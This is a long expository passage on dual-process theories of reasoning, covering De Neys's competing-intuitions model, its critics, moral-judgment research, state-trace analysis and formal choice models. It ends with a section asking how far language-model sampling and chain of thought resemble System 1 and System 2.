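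Bago and De Neys also asked people to justify their answers at each stage. People who were right at the end could usually explain why, but those who were right at the first stage often struggled to. So deliberation may matter even when it doesn't change the answer, because it can give people reasons they can state. The difference also suggests that an early "5 cents" and a worked-out "5 cents" come from different processes, just as an adult remembers that 3 × 10 is 30 while a child learning to multiply may add 10 + 10 + 10.

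### Whether people who err notice a conflict

Other experiments focus on people who get the answer wrong. In one standard problem, a small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and a large tray holds 100 marbles, 9 of them red. You choose a tray and win a prize if you draw a red marble from it. The small tray gives you a 10% chance and the large tray 9%, but people often prefer the large tray because it holds more red marbles.

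Experimenters compare this problem with a control problem in which the large tray holds 11 red marbles. The large tray is now the better choice whether one counts red marbles or compares proportions. Someone who only counts red marbles should find the two problems equally easy, since the large tray has more of them in both.

In most such studies, though, people who choose wrongly take longer and are less confident in their answer on the conflict problem than on the control. Several experimenters found the same sensitivity when they limited deliberation with time pressure or memory load. De Neys concludes that even people who err have intuitively processed the competing answer to some degree. He also cites studies from 2016 and 2017 that did not find the effect.

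Slower and less confident answers are evidence against the idea that people who make these errors are unaware of them, but weaker evidence that the correct answer came to mind. You can feel uneasy about 10 cents without thinking of another price, and a tray with 9 red marbles in 100 may look unpromising to someone who never compares it with a tray with 1 in 10. The two-response experiments provide better evidence against exclusivity because people in them actually give the correct answer.

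### How deliberation could start

De Neys has a second objection to exclusivity, which doesn't depend on how well an experimenter can prevent deliberation. If people deliberate only some of the time, something has to start the process. In many default-interventionist accounts, System 2 monitors the answers from System 1 and intervenes when they conflict with its own. But if only deliberation can produce "5 cents", that answer can't conflict with "10 cents" until the person has already deliberated, so the conflict can't be what starts deliberation.

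Theorists have proposed several solutions, and *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* finds a problem with each. One proposal is that System 2 always runs at low effort and works harder when it detects a conflict. But if a low-effort check can produce "5 cents", the answer never needed demanding deliberation, and if it can't, the check has nothing to compare with "10 cents". Another proposal adds a third system to compare the answers from the other two, but it can't compare them until System 2 has produced one.

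Sloman's design runs both systems from the start, so it needs no mechanism for switching between them. De Neys objects that people would then spend effort deliberating even on problems that intuition handles well. Checking whether the two systems agreed would also mean waiting for the slow one, which would remove the fast system's speed advantage.

The remaining possibility is that people who have an intuition deliberate only if someone prompts them. De Neys accepts that this is coherent. The idea explains why many people stop at 10 cents, but not why others start with 10 cents, reconsider without prompting and arrive at 5.

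### De Neys's model of competing intuitions

De Neys's own solution is to let the fast process supply both answers. When two intuitions conflict and neither is much stronger than the other, the person becomes uncertain and starts to deliberate. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1, then uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation begins when uncertainty, U, rises above a threshold, say 0.7. Someone whose intuition for 10 cents has a strength of 0.9, and whose intuition for 5 cents has a strength of 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.4 and answers "10 cents" without further thought, perhaps with a slight doubt. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, uncertainty is 0.9 and the person deliberates. A third person might have strengths of 0.2 and 0.9 and answer "5 cents" at once. The model can accommodate quick errors, quick correct answers and errors that come with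 some doubt.

It also explains how deliberation stops. Thinking changes the strengths of the intuitions, which changes U. If the person with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 finds a reason to reject 10 cents, and its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.2, uncertainty drops to 0.5 and deliberation ends. Thinking can also prolong deliberation. If the same person looks for a reason to believe 10 cents and finds none, its strength might fall only to 0.7, which makes the two intuitions equally strong and raises uncertainty to its maximum of 1. The answer may still be wrong when deliberation ends, because people can also use deliberation to justify a wrong intuition.

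According to De Neys, most of these correct intuitions come from practice. Schools teach fractions, so adults may respond automatically to the proportions in the marble problem as well as to the number of red marbles. He concedes that there is little direct evidence for this account.

The formula is a first sketch, as De Neys acknowledges. Two very weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, even though the weak pair hardly seems worth deliberating about. He suggests multiplying the original expression by both strengths:

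U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂.

This gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But when an unfamiliar problem prompts no intuition, both strengths are zero. The original formula then gives an uncertainty of 1, so the person deliberates, as De Neys intends, whereas the revised formula gives zero, so the person would never start deliberating. The same happens whenever only one intuition comes to mind, however weak it is. The revision can therefore work only for cases with two intuitions, and the model would need another rule for other cases.

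Real choices may also involve more than two intuitions, as David Grüning and Joachim Krueger point out in a commentary published with De Neys's article. In their example, a cupcake's taste has a strength of 0.8, while an apple has 0.6 for taste and 0.5 for health. The person chooses the cupcake if the strongest intuition decides, but the apple if strengths add up, by 1.1 to 0.8. The two rules also differ in when they predict that people will deliberate. Suppose the apple instead has 0.6 for taste and two minor advantages worth 0.1 each. Uncertainty is 0.8 if only the strongest intuitions count, but 1 if strengths add up, because the options then tie at 0.8. An experimenter could add small advantages to one option and see whether people begin to hesitate.

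### Replies to the revised theory

De Neys's article appeared online in 2022, and the journal published it with 34 commentaries the following year. In one of these, *Illusory intuitions*, Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023) question whether the fast process supplies logical answers. Handley's earlier experiments had suggested that it did. When people judged only whether a conclusion was believable, a conflict between its believability and its validity still affected their judgments, as though they had checked the logic without meaning to.

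Later work led Handley and colleagues to a different explanation. In the experiments' valid arguments, the conclusion superficially matched the premises, such as in whether the statements were positive or negative, but in the invalid versions it did not. For example, given the premises "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains", the valid conclusion "the match is off" repeats the wording of the first premise, while the invalid conclusion "the match is not off" adds a negation. Ghasemi and others then tested invalid arguments whose conclusions superficially matched their premises, and the supposed logical intuition was just as strong.

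If so, a fast process can give the logical answer without responding to logic, and will give the wrong answer when the superficial cue favors it. De Neys can accept much of this, since he claims that the two processes can produce the same answer and allows that intuition may track a stand-in for logical validity. But this concession makes it less clear what people have automated through practice. It also affects how far the two-response results generalize, because a correct first answer to one version of a problem doesn't show whether the person has learned the principle or is relying on a cue in the wording. Someone relying on a cue may fail a reworded problem that someone who has learned the principle should still solve.

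Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that dual-process theorists gave up exclusivity long ago. They have a point, since Evans and Stanovich had rejected the equation of correct answers with Type 2 processes by 2013. But theorists can reject the equation in general and still rely on it to explain errors on particular tasks, which is what De Neys accuses them of doing. Newman and Thompson prefer to explain the start of deliberation by a "feeling of rightness", the confidence that accompanies an intuitive answer. De Neys replies that this doesn't explain why confidence would be low when nothing outside the person signals a mistake. He thinks a competing intuition would explain it.

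Melnikoff and Bargh argue in their commentary for abandoning the two systems. If theorists can't explain how people switch between them without contradiction, they say, perhaps there are no systems to switch between. They recommend asking how much time and effort a type of problem takes, and under what conditions people start each part of the reasoning intentionally. As a working alternative, they offer a model by Falk Lieder and colleagues, in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in different situations. For example, someone who has often lost marks by trusting a hunch on word problems would learn to spend longer on them.

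The argument identifies a problem in the theory, but that isn't enough to show that the things the theory describes don't exist. De Neys points out that a theory with a single process of varying intensity also has to explain why people move from little effort to a lot. Melnikoff and Bargh claim that Lieder's model becomes paradoxical when restated in terms of two systems, because System 1 can't learn from occasions when the person ignores it. But a person can set aside an intuitive answer while the intuitive process continues to run and learn. In De Neys's model, System 1 remains active throughout deliberation.

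Lieder's model exposes a gap in De Neys's argument. De Neys claims that if the fast process can't supply the correct answer, people have no reliable internal way of telling that they need to deliberate. Yet a person could learn from feedback that short puzzles with round numbers are often traps, and later slow down on seeing one, even with nobody there to correct them and no intuition that the answer is 5 cents. This cue would miss some traps and raise some false alarms, but people's performance on these problems is hardly reliable either. The puzzle about switching is therefore a weaker reason to give up exclusivity than the experiments on first answers.

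### The same charge against the theory of moral judgment

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment divides moral thinking into an emotional process and a more calculating one. Its standard test is the trolley problem. A runaway train will kill five workers unless you pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge. More people are willing to pull the lever than to push the man. Researchers usually label the choice to save the five "utilitarian", since it has the better consequences, and attribute it to the calculating process. They label the refusal "deontological", since it follows a rule against certain acts, and attribute it to the emotional process.

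Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that this practice makes the theory unfalsifiable. To infer the process from the choice, researchers have to assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same option, and that nobody makes a mistake in carrying it out. If half the participants pull the lever, researchers usually conclude that half reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule. But the same result could arise if everyone answered at random, if some people asked what a virtuous person would do, or if everyone used a single kind of reasoning with a 50% error rate.

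The problem is easy to state algebraically. Let u be the share of people who reason about consequences, let everyone else follow the rule, and let e be the chance that someone's choice fails to match their reasoning. The share who pull the lever is then

u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e.

If 60% pull the lever, u could be 60% with no errors, 70% with an error rate of 25%, or 100% with an error rate of 40%, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Some statistical models estimate the two inclinations separately, but Quinlan and Cohen object that these also assume error-free reasoning. When someone doesn't make the expected choice, the models treat the inclination as absent, though the person may have had it and made an error.

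This criticism is convincing against studies that infer the process from the choice, but less so against the whole theory. Quinlan and Cohen also say that core behavioural findings directly contradict the theory's assumptions, which could not happen if those assumptions were unfalsifiable. Their criticism is better understood as an argument that one common method assumes the theory and so can't test it.

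Greene's commentary on *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* relies partly on studies in which patients with damage to the hippocampus, or to one part of the amygdala, made fewer utilitarian judgments than other people. Random answering would not explain why damage to these areas shifts choices in a particular direction, although the researchers still had to decide which choices to call utilitarian. Greene accepts that neither kind of judgment is reliably faster and concludes that "it's not about fast versus slow". He keeps the distinction between emotional and rational responses but gives up the difference in speed, the feature for which dual-process theories are best known.

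The two-response experiments avoid part of this problem. Bago and De Neys also label answers in advance, but they infer deliberation from how much time and mental capacity people have, not from their answers. A correct answer under pressure can therefore count against exclusivity. Researchers who treat every correct answer as a sign of System 2 could never discover that a correct answer came before deliberation.

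### Progress or rescue

Theorists often revise a theory when evidence goes against it, which is not wrong in itself. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of revisions by whether they lead to new predictions and whether some of those predictions come true. Revisions that only accommodate known results serve to rescue the theory from the evidence.

On this standard, giving up exclusivity was progress, because it led to two predictions that could have failed. Both come from a new account of why intelligent people do better on these problems. The older view was that they are better at correcting a wrong intuition. The newer view is that they are more likely to start with the right one, so cognitive ability should predict people's first answers and not just their ability to change them. De Neys cites a 2020 study by Raoelison, Thompson and himself that supports this, though he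 wants further tests on other kinds of problem. The newer view also implies that training should improve people's first answers, and he calls the early results promising.

The model of competing intuitions does not yet deserve the same credit. Researchers cannot observe the strength of an intuition directly. If they infer that two intuitions were close in strength whenever a person deliberated, and far apart whenever the person did not, the model fits every result, just as the labels System 1 and System 2 did. Its extra options, such as accounting for how much the strengths fluctuate or how quickly they rise, make it even easier to fit.

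Researchers could avoid this by measuring strength separately. They might record how often people under time pressure choose each answer to a set of problems, and then predict which problems a second group will spend longest on without a deadline. The second group should take longest on problems that split the first group evenly and least time on those where the first group nearly all agreed, whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. If the times did not follow that order, that would be evidence against the model.

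Even if the prediction held, it would not show that there are two kinds of thinking. De Neys says his argument works equally well if intuition and deliberation are one process running at different intensities. Comparing first and second answers can show what people manage with little time and what they add with more, but telling whether there is one process or two requires a different kind of test.

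## Statistical tests of whether one process is enough

One rival to two-system theories holds that intuition and deliberation work in the same way. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that both follow rules, where a rule is any link of the form "if these cues, then this judgment". Such a rule can be a formula someone applies on paper or an association they never notice.

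The same rule can produce both intuitive and deliberate judgments. If you have heard of only one of two tennis players, you might assume without thinking that the one you know is better, or you could deliberately adopt that assumption as a policy. Predictions of Wimbledon men's singles matches based on name recognition alone were at least as accurate as predictions based on the official rankings.

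Kruglanski and Gigerenzer explain the effects of hurry and memory load on people's answers by how people select rules. In their account, the task and the person's memory limit which rules are available, and the person chooses among them according to how well each seems to suit the situation and how much mental capacity is free. Someone with little free capacity can use only the easy rules.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account is hard to tell apart from Evans and Stanovich's because the two make similar predictions. Suppose an experimenter trains people until a statistical rule is easy for them, and picks a stereotype that they find hard to apply. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would expect memory load to interfere with using the stereotype but not the rule. Evans and Stanovich could expect the same, because they count well-practised rules as Type 1. To test whether there is one process or two,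 a theorist has to specify a mechanism and work out what it predicts beyond the answers people give.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, ran such a test with a stock-picking game. Each of 128 people made 60 choices between two stocks. Four experts had given each stock a plus or a minus, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right. The experimenters told one group to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time.

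They then compared three step-by-step rules with a network model. One rule follows the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other, another counts the pluses, and the third weights each expert by reliability. In the network model, the experts and stocks are linked nodes that strengthen or weaken one another until one stock comes out ahead. The models predict different choices, response times and levels of confidence. For example, extra information always adds steps to a weighted sum, but it can help the network settle faster if it agrees with the existing information.

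The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious their decisions felt, and the reflective group made better choices. But the mix of strategies was the same in both groups, and the network model fitted most people best in each. If deliberation were a separate, rule-based process, more people in the reflective group should have fitted one of the step-by-step rules.

The result supports a single mechanism for combining evidence that is already in view. It is weaker evidence about deliberation in general, because the theory behind the network model also includes deliberate activity that monitors the network and changes the information in it. A two-process theorist could call that Type 2 thinking. The result does not clearly support Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's theory either. The step-by-step rules did worse, and if the links in a network also count as if-then rules, their theory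 would have been consistent with either outcome.

### How state-trace analysis works

Most experiments don't have rival models that predict response times. Researchers usually argue for two processes from an interaction, meaning that one factor has a larger effect under some conditions than others. In the belief-bias experiments, for instance, time pressure reduced the effect of logical validity on people's judgments and increased the effect of believability.

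An interaction can arise from a single process if the scale of measurement is uneven. Suppose that arguments vary only in how strong they seem, and that the chance of accepting one follows an S-shaped curve. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 might raise acceptance from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 2 to 3 raises acceptance from 88% to 95%. The same increase in strength adds 23 points in the first case and only 7 in the second, because the curve flattens as acceptance nears its limit of 100%.

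State-trace analysis avoids this problem by using only the order of the results. The researcher plots each kind of argument as a point on a graph with one measure on each axis, such as the share of arguments that people accept with time pressure and the share they accept without it. If a single variable drives both measures, and neither measure falls as that variable rises, all the points must lie on one rising curve.

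Three invented points, (0.4, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4), show how two measures can rule out a single underlying variable. Both measures rise from the first point to the second, but from the second to the third, the first measure rises while the second falls. If both measures rose with one variable, that variable would have to be both higher and lower at the third point than at the second, which is impossible. Stretching or squeezing either scale doesn't help, because the order of the values stays the same. A falling curve can't fit the points either, because both measures rise between the first two. If the third point were (0.7, 0.51) instead, a single rising curve could pass through all three, however uneven the gaps between them.

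Chance variation in the averages can produce a small dip even when the true curve always rises. Researchers therefore find the rising curve that best fits the data, simulate many experiments in which that curve is true, and count how often the simulated points stray from a rising curve at least as far as the real ones did. If this rarely happens, they reject the hypothesis that a single variable is enough.

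Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to evidence that Evans and Stanovich had cited for two types of process. One experiment, by Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes, studied belief bias under time pressure. People accepted invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions least often, followed by valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, invalid arguments with believable ones, and valid arguments with believable ones. This order was very nearly the same with and without the deadline, and a single curve fitted the four points well.

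The re-analysis covered 16 data sets from nine papers. Only three included the standard deviations that the test needs, and none of those three ruled out a single variable. For the other 13, the standard deviation had to be assumed. Six ruled out a single variable when it was set at 0.10, but none did at 0.20 or 0.30. The researchers consider 0.10 optimistic, since similar experiments had average standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25.

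This weakens Evans and Stanovich's argument, at least as an interpretation of these averages, that a single process should have produced more guessing under pressure. But the result depends partly on not finding points out of order, and the test may have had little chance of finding them, because an experiment with four conditions gives them few opportunities to occur. The six possible exceptions also include comparisons that matter to the theory, such as the one between people with low and high working memory capacity. A new experiment with more conditions and complete data would be better evidence than another re-analysis.

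### Inductive and deductive judgments

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and inductively strong if its premises make the conclusion likely. Many dual-process theorists expect judgments of validity to rely more on Type 2 processes than judgments of strength do. *Two Kinds of Reasoning* reports an early test in which people were instructed to judge the same arguments for both correctness and strength. The effect of the instructions depended on the type of argument, which seemed to rule out the idea that people make both judgments on a single scale from weak to certain.

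Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested that inference with models based on signal detection theory. In these models, a person accepts an argument if it feels stronger than some threshold. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones.

A change of threshold alone can produce an interaction between an argument's validity and the type of judgment. Suppose the felt strength of arguments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones. Someone judging inductive strength might set the threshold for accepting an argument at 0, and so accept 98% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, a gap of 48 points. Someone judging deductive validity might use a stricter threshold of 1 and accept 84% and 16%, a gap of 68 points. Validity seems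 to matter more for deduction, but both people sense the strength of the arguments equally well.

The researchers built a large set of models with either one or two dimensions of strength, and with thresholds that either could or could not differ between the two tasks. They tested these models with signed difference analysis, which extends state-trace analysis to models with several variables. This method rejects a model if the measures rise and fall between conditions in a combination that is impossible under the model.

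Stephens and colleagues used data from an earlier study by Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer, a database of similar experiments, and a new experiment of their own. In the new experiment, for one class of arguments, the effect of validity depended on the instructions. Psychologists usually take this kind of interaction as a sign of two processes. In a supplementary analysis, however, the interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation, compared with 41% for validity itself.

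The only testable model that could explain all three sources had a single dimension of strength and separate thresholds for induction and deduction. The data ruled out every testable model with two dimensions. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, reached the same conclusion from three more experiments.

Defenders of two processes can reply that this method can reject only testable models. A two-dimensional model with enough freedom to fit any result remains possible, though surviving the test doesn't support it. Defenders can also say that asking for inductive judgments doesn't necessarily prevent Type 2 thinking, since people may use working memory to judge what is likely as well as what is certain. And deciding to be strict about an argument could itself be a Type 2 process, even if it changes only the threshold. But defenders who protect the theory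 in these ways give up one of the examples that made it attractive.

### Why counting dimensions doesn't count processes

A single rising curve is compatible with two processes if they affect both measures in the same way. Suppose intuition and deliberation each add to a person's confidence in an answer, and both measures depend only on the total. Experimenters could strengthen intuition in one condition and deliberation in another, and all the points would still lie on one curve. Two processes that always rise and fall together would also produce a single curve. Stephens and colleagues accept this, and argue only that a single process is the simpler explanation when the data don't require two.

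Points that don't fit one curve show that at least two things vary, but that doesn't prove there are two systems. One of the things that varies could be the threshold for saying yes. In signal detection theory, a person can have one way of assessing arguments and still vary in both how well they tell good arguments from bad and how cautious they are about saying yes.

Averaging can also create a second dimension where no individual has one. Suppose everyone's score on the second measure is the square of their score on the first, so that a single curve describes every person exactly. In one condition, everybody scores 0.5 and 0.25. In another, half the people score 0 on both measures and the other half score 0.9 and 0.81, so the averages are 0.45 and 0.405. The first condition has the higher average on one measure and the lower average on the other, so no rising curve fits the averages. Something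 like this happened in research on how people learn categories, where evidence for a second dimension disappeared once researchers separated people who had learned well from those who had not.

### Which process takes priority

Researchers can also use formal models to compare one two-process theory with another. In *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on De Neys's article, Sherman and Klein (2023) point out that many models reverse the default-interventionist order, making System 2 the default. In Larry Jacoby's model of recognition memory, a feeling of familiarity determines the answer only when a person fails to recollect the event. In Keith Payne's work on racial bias, people rely on stereotypes only when they can't tell whether a picture shows a gun or a tool. According to Sherman and Klein, models of this kind have fitted the data better in direct comparisons,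 including on classic judgment problems like the ones about Linda and the trays of marbles.

The two orders can lead to different results. Let c be the chance that the slow process finds the correct answer and a the chance that the fast process produces the tempting wrong one. If the slow process takes priority, people give the tempting answer only when the slow process fails and the fast process produces that answer, with probability (1 − c)a. If the fast process takes priority, they give the tempting answer whenever the fast process produces it, with probability a.

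Suppose the fast process produces the tempting answer with probability a = 0.5, and a memory load cuts c, the probability that the slow process produces the correct answer, from 0.6 to 0.3. If the slow process overrides the fast one, tempting answers rise from 20% to 35%. If the fast process overrides the slow one, tempting answers stay at 50%, correct answers fall from 30% to 15%, and more people guess. The finding that memory load strengthens belief bias fits the first pattern better.

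However, these equations describe which process determines the answer, and the dispute about defaults is partly about which process runs first. If the fast process always runs first, and the slow process overrides it whenever the slow process finds the correct answer, the chance of a tempting answer is still a(1 − c). This is how Evans and Stanovich describe successful intervention. A better fit for the model with System 2 as the default therefore counts against theories in which people deliberate only when intuition offers nothing adequate, but researchers would need evidence about timing to show that deliberation comes first.

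Sherman and Klein would prefer to drop the two systems and measure each process separately. Sherman's group uses a model in which a third process settles conflicts between an automatic response and an intended one. They found that short deadlines weaken both the intended response and the process that settles conflicts. They could discover this because the model doesn't assign either one to a system in advance.

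### A model of choice that data can reject

Two-system theories of choice have often been too loose to fail, and economists have tried to write down stricter ones. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, build a model from three components. System 2 has a strict ranking of the options and always picks the best one available. System 1 gives each option a weight, w, which might reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. The third component, α, is the probability that System 2 makes the choice. The probability of choosing option x from a menu S is then

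P(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x)/w(S) + α if x is the best option in S,

and the same without the final α if it is not. Here w(S) is the sum of the weights on the menu.

Suppose someone's System 2 ranks salad above soup and soup above a burger, while System 1 gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3. System 2 decides with probability α = 0.25, and otherwise System 1 chooses in proportion to its weights. From the full menu, this person chooses salad 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 1/6 + 0.25), soup 25% and the burger 37.5%. When only salad and soup are available, the person chooses each 50% of the time.

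Adding the burger raises the odds of salad against soup from even to 1.5 to 1. The burger takes some of System 1's choices, while System 2 still chooses the salad. In this model, a new option always improves the odds of the best option against the others. If System 1 made every choice, the odds between two options would stay the same whatever else was on the menu. A researcher can use shifts in the odds to recover the ranking, the weights and α from choices among two and three options.

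Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choice probabilities fit the model if and only if they meet five conditions. Several patterns would therefore reject it:

| Pattern of choice | Why the model rules it out |
|---|---|
| The person has no chance of choosing some option | System 1 gives every option a positive weight |
| Adding an option leaves another option's probability unchanged or raises it | The new option always takes some of System 1's choices |
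| With three options, adding the third never changes the odds between the other two | This happens only if System 2 is never active |
| Each option gains on the next in a circle when the third joins them | The shifts would imply a circular ranking |
| Removing one of the lower-ranked options helps another by the wrong amount | The gain has to be proportional to how often people chose the option that was removed |

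The last restriction is the most exacting, and it applies to every pair of options. When one option is removed, the increase in the other's share, divided by its new share and then by the removed option's original share, must equal 1/(1 − α). Removing the burger raises the chance of soup from 25% to 50%. The increase is half of the new figure, and dividing that half by the burger's original 37.5% gives 4/3. Removing the soup raises the chance of the burger from 37.5% to 56.25%. The increase is a third of the new figure, and dividing that third by the soup's original 25% also gives 4/3. If a researcher found 4/3 in one case and 2 in the other, with enough choices to rule out chance, the model would be wrong.

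A further condition links the gains to the ranking. Removing each of the three dishes in turn leaves a pair, and the proportional gains of the lower-ranked dish in each pair must add up to 1. Here they do, with gains of 1/6 for the burger without salad, 1/3 for the burger without soup and 1/2 for the soup without the burger.

The basic model rules out the attraction effect, a well-known finding in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes people choose the better one more often. Masatlioglu and Vu can allow for the effect by assuming that some options are sometimes unavailable or go unnoticed, but that is a different model with more to estimate.

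The model also makes some surprising predictions. In one example, a person chooses one option less often than its rivals from every pair and every set of three. The model can still identify that option as System 2's top-ranked and predict that it will be chosen most often when all four are offered, at 28% against 24% for each of the others. This happens when System 1 gives the option a low weight and the small but constant bonus from System 2 counts for more as the menu grows. Ranking the options by popularity in the smaller menus would give the opposite prediction. The model can also produce circular majorities across pairs, though neither system would alone.

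The published fit of Masatlioglu and Vu's model to data is a less demanding test than these. In an experiment by Peter Roelofsma and Daniel Read, 88 people chose between pairs of payments, which ranged from 7 guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. The model fit the results better than a standard logit model, with an adjusted R² of 0.95 against 0.45. It also did slightly better than a much more flexible model with twice as many parameters, which had an adjusted R² of 0.89, although the two tied on another measure of fit.

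But these were choices between two options, so they couldn't test the predictions about adding a third. Each person answered each question only once, so the estimate of 0.625 for α may describe how often each person deliberates, or it may reflect differences between people who would each make the same choice every time. The mathematics also doesn't require α to represent System 2. Masatlioglu and Vu note that it could equally be the chance that someone remembers which option is best, or the chance that they follow a recommendation.

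Whether choice data can refute the model depends heavily on keeping α the same for every menu. If α can vary freely, the model with three options fits any pattern in which every option has some chance of being chosen, except one that System 1 could produce alone. The choices may also fail to reveal what the person prefers. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each three-quarters of the time, and chooses each option equally often when offered all three. At least three different rankings then fit these choices, and for any two options the rankings differ on which is better.

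Psychologists have good reason to think that α varies. In De Neys's account, people deliberate when two intuitions are close in strength, so a choice between salad and soup might prompt more thought than one between salad and a burger. A theory could include this and still be testable if it had a rule, fixed in advance, for how α depends on the options, such as that α rises as their System 1 weights get closer. Without such a rule, the looser model is nearly as hard to reject as the verbal theories.

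## How far sampling and chain of thought resemble System 1 and System 2

In Masatlioglu and Vu's model of choice, System 1 picks an option at random and System 2 always takes the best one. A language model samples its chain of thought as well as its direct answers, so treating sampling as System 1 and chain of thought as System 2 does not cleanly separate the two. The usual mapping, of direct answers to System 1 and reasoned answers to System 2, has some experimental support, and some who use it make only modest claims for it.

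### The case for the mapping

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski made an early case for this resemblance in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models...* (2023). They gave several generations of OpenAI's models puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Earlier models often gave that answer, as people do. The later chat models tended to write out some working and answer correctly, as one would expect if written steps served the function of System 2.

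In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer either intuitive or analytical answers. They used 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts, and each question had one answer of each kind. Cognitive scientists wrote an example for each shortcut, GPT-4o generated the rest, and the experts revised about a fifth of the answers. The analytical answers were much longer at first, so the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths before training, to averages of 82 and 84 tokens.

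On AddSub, a set of arithmetic problems, the original Llama model scored 82.5%. Training it towards the analytical style raised this to 89.9%, and training it towards the intuitive style lowered it to 80.8%. The intuitive style did better on commonsense questions, but improved on the original model by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. The analytical style sometimes lowered accuracy considerably on these questions. On one test, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 60.9% with one training method, but only to 67.4% with another.

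These results are good evidence that different styles suit different questions, and they contradict the idea that the System 2 style is always better. They are weaker evidence that a model has two systems. The researchers designed the training answers to fit the theory's description, so the results show that a model can learn to answer in either style. The analytically trained models also wrote longer answers when tested, even though the training answers were equally long, so their advantage in arithmetic may come from the extra tokens.

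Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven intermediate models on mixtures of the two styles, and accuracy changed steadily with the mixture. They take this as a sign of a spectrum between the two kinds of reasoning, but a model that switches between two distinct styles could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions analytically, with 90% accuracy, and the rest intuitively, with 80% accuracy. Its average accuracy is 80 + 10p percent, which rises steadily with p even though every answer belongs to one style or the other. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining individual answers.

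Another defence of the mapping is that it concerns function rather than mechanism. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) uses the terms as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting AI systems by whether they compute an answer in one pass or in many steps, and explicitly does not claim that neural networks work as human minds do. On this view, "System 2" refers to a function that anything able to solve problems slowly and in stages can perform.

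People who apply the terms "System 1" and "System 2" to language models disagree about what counts as System 2. Roitman describes GPT-4 and similar models as System 2 machines because they produce text one token at a time, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, instead compares language models to System 1. Sun argues that, like human intuition, they work by association, exploit statistical patterns, learn from repeated experience and lack step-by-step executive control. Sun concludes that explicit thinking requires a separate symbolic system alongside the language model.

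Reasoning models have since weakened Sun's point about steps, but the timing of the two works doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Roitman classifies models by the number of passes, while Sun classifies them by how they learned and what guides their output. Both features are real, but Roitman and Sun assign the same models to opposite systems because they use different ones.

### Checking the features one at a time

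Speed fits the comparison best. A one-word answer takes about one pass through the model, and writing 500 tokens of reasoning first adds about 500 more. But a model that writes a 1,000-word story without any reasoning also makes more than 1,000 passes, and that alone doesn't make the story deliberate. The number of passes therefore separates direct answers from reasoned ones only when the final answers are about equally long.

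The comparison fits effort less well. Mental effort tires people, and a second task interferes with it. A long chain of thought uses more electricity and costs more money, but it does not tire the model, whose weights do not change during a conversation.

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025), which proposes hypotheses for others to test, takes the comparison with effort much further. It starts from experiments in which reasoning models wrote more tokens as puzzles got harder, but fewer once the puzzles became very hard. People's pupils show a similar pattern when they memorise digits, widening as the list grows and narrowing once it is too long to remember. The paper suggests that models, like people, withdraw effort from hopeless tasks, and that periods of "rest" may restore their performance.

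A pause between two identical requests changes neither the weights nor the input, so it can't change the probabilities the model computes. A fresh conversation might help by removing earlier text that misleads the model, but this would change the input rather than let the model recover. Two curves of the same shape can also have different causes. The paper cites a critic who attributed many of the failures to unsolvable puzzles and limits on output, although a later replication found that the models still struggled with harder versions.

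Under Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition, a Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. A reasoning model starts a chain of thought when it receives a question because training has made that the likely continuation. By this test, the chain is as autonomous as a direct answer.

A user exerts some control from outside by choosing an effort setting. Within the model, the chain of thought ends when the model samples a token that ends it, and the same network assigns probabilities to that token and all the others. A sentence such as "let me check that again" exerts a kind of control by steering what the model writes next, but the first line of a story also does this.

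A chain of thought can also look like cognitive decoupling, in which people keep a supposition separate from their beliefs. The chain might include the supposition that the ball costs 10 cents, a calculation showing that the total is then too high, and a rejection of the supposition. The rejected price stays in the text, though, and every later pass takes it as input along with the words that reject it. The text alone can't show whether the network keeps the supposition separate from anything like beliefs. To test this, researchers could insert false suppositions into chains, clearly marked as such, and measure how often they affect the final answer.

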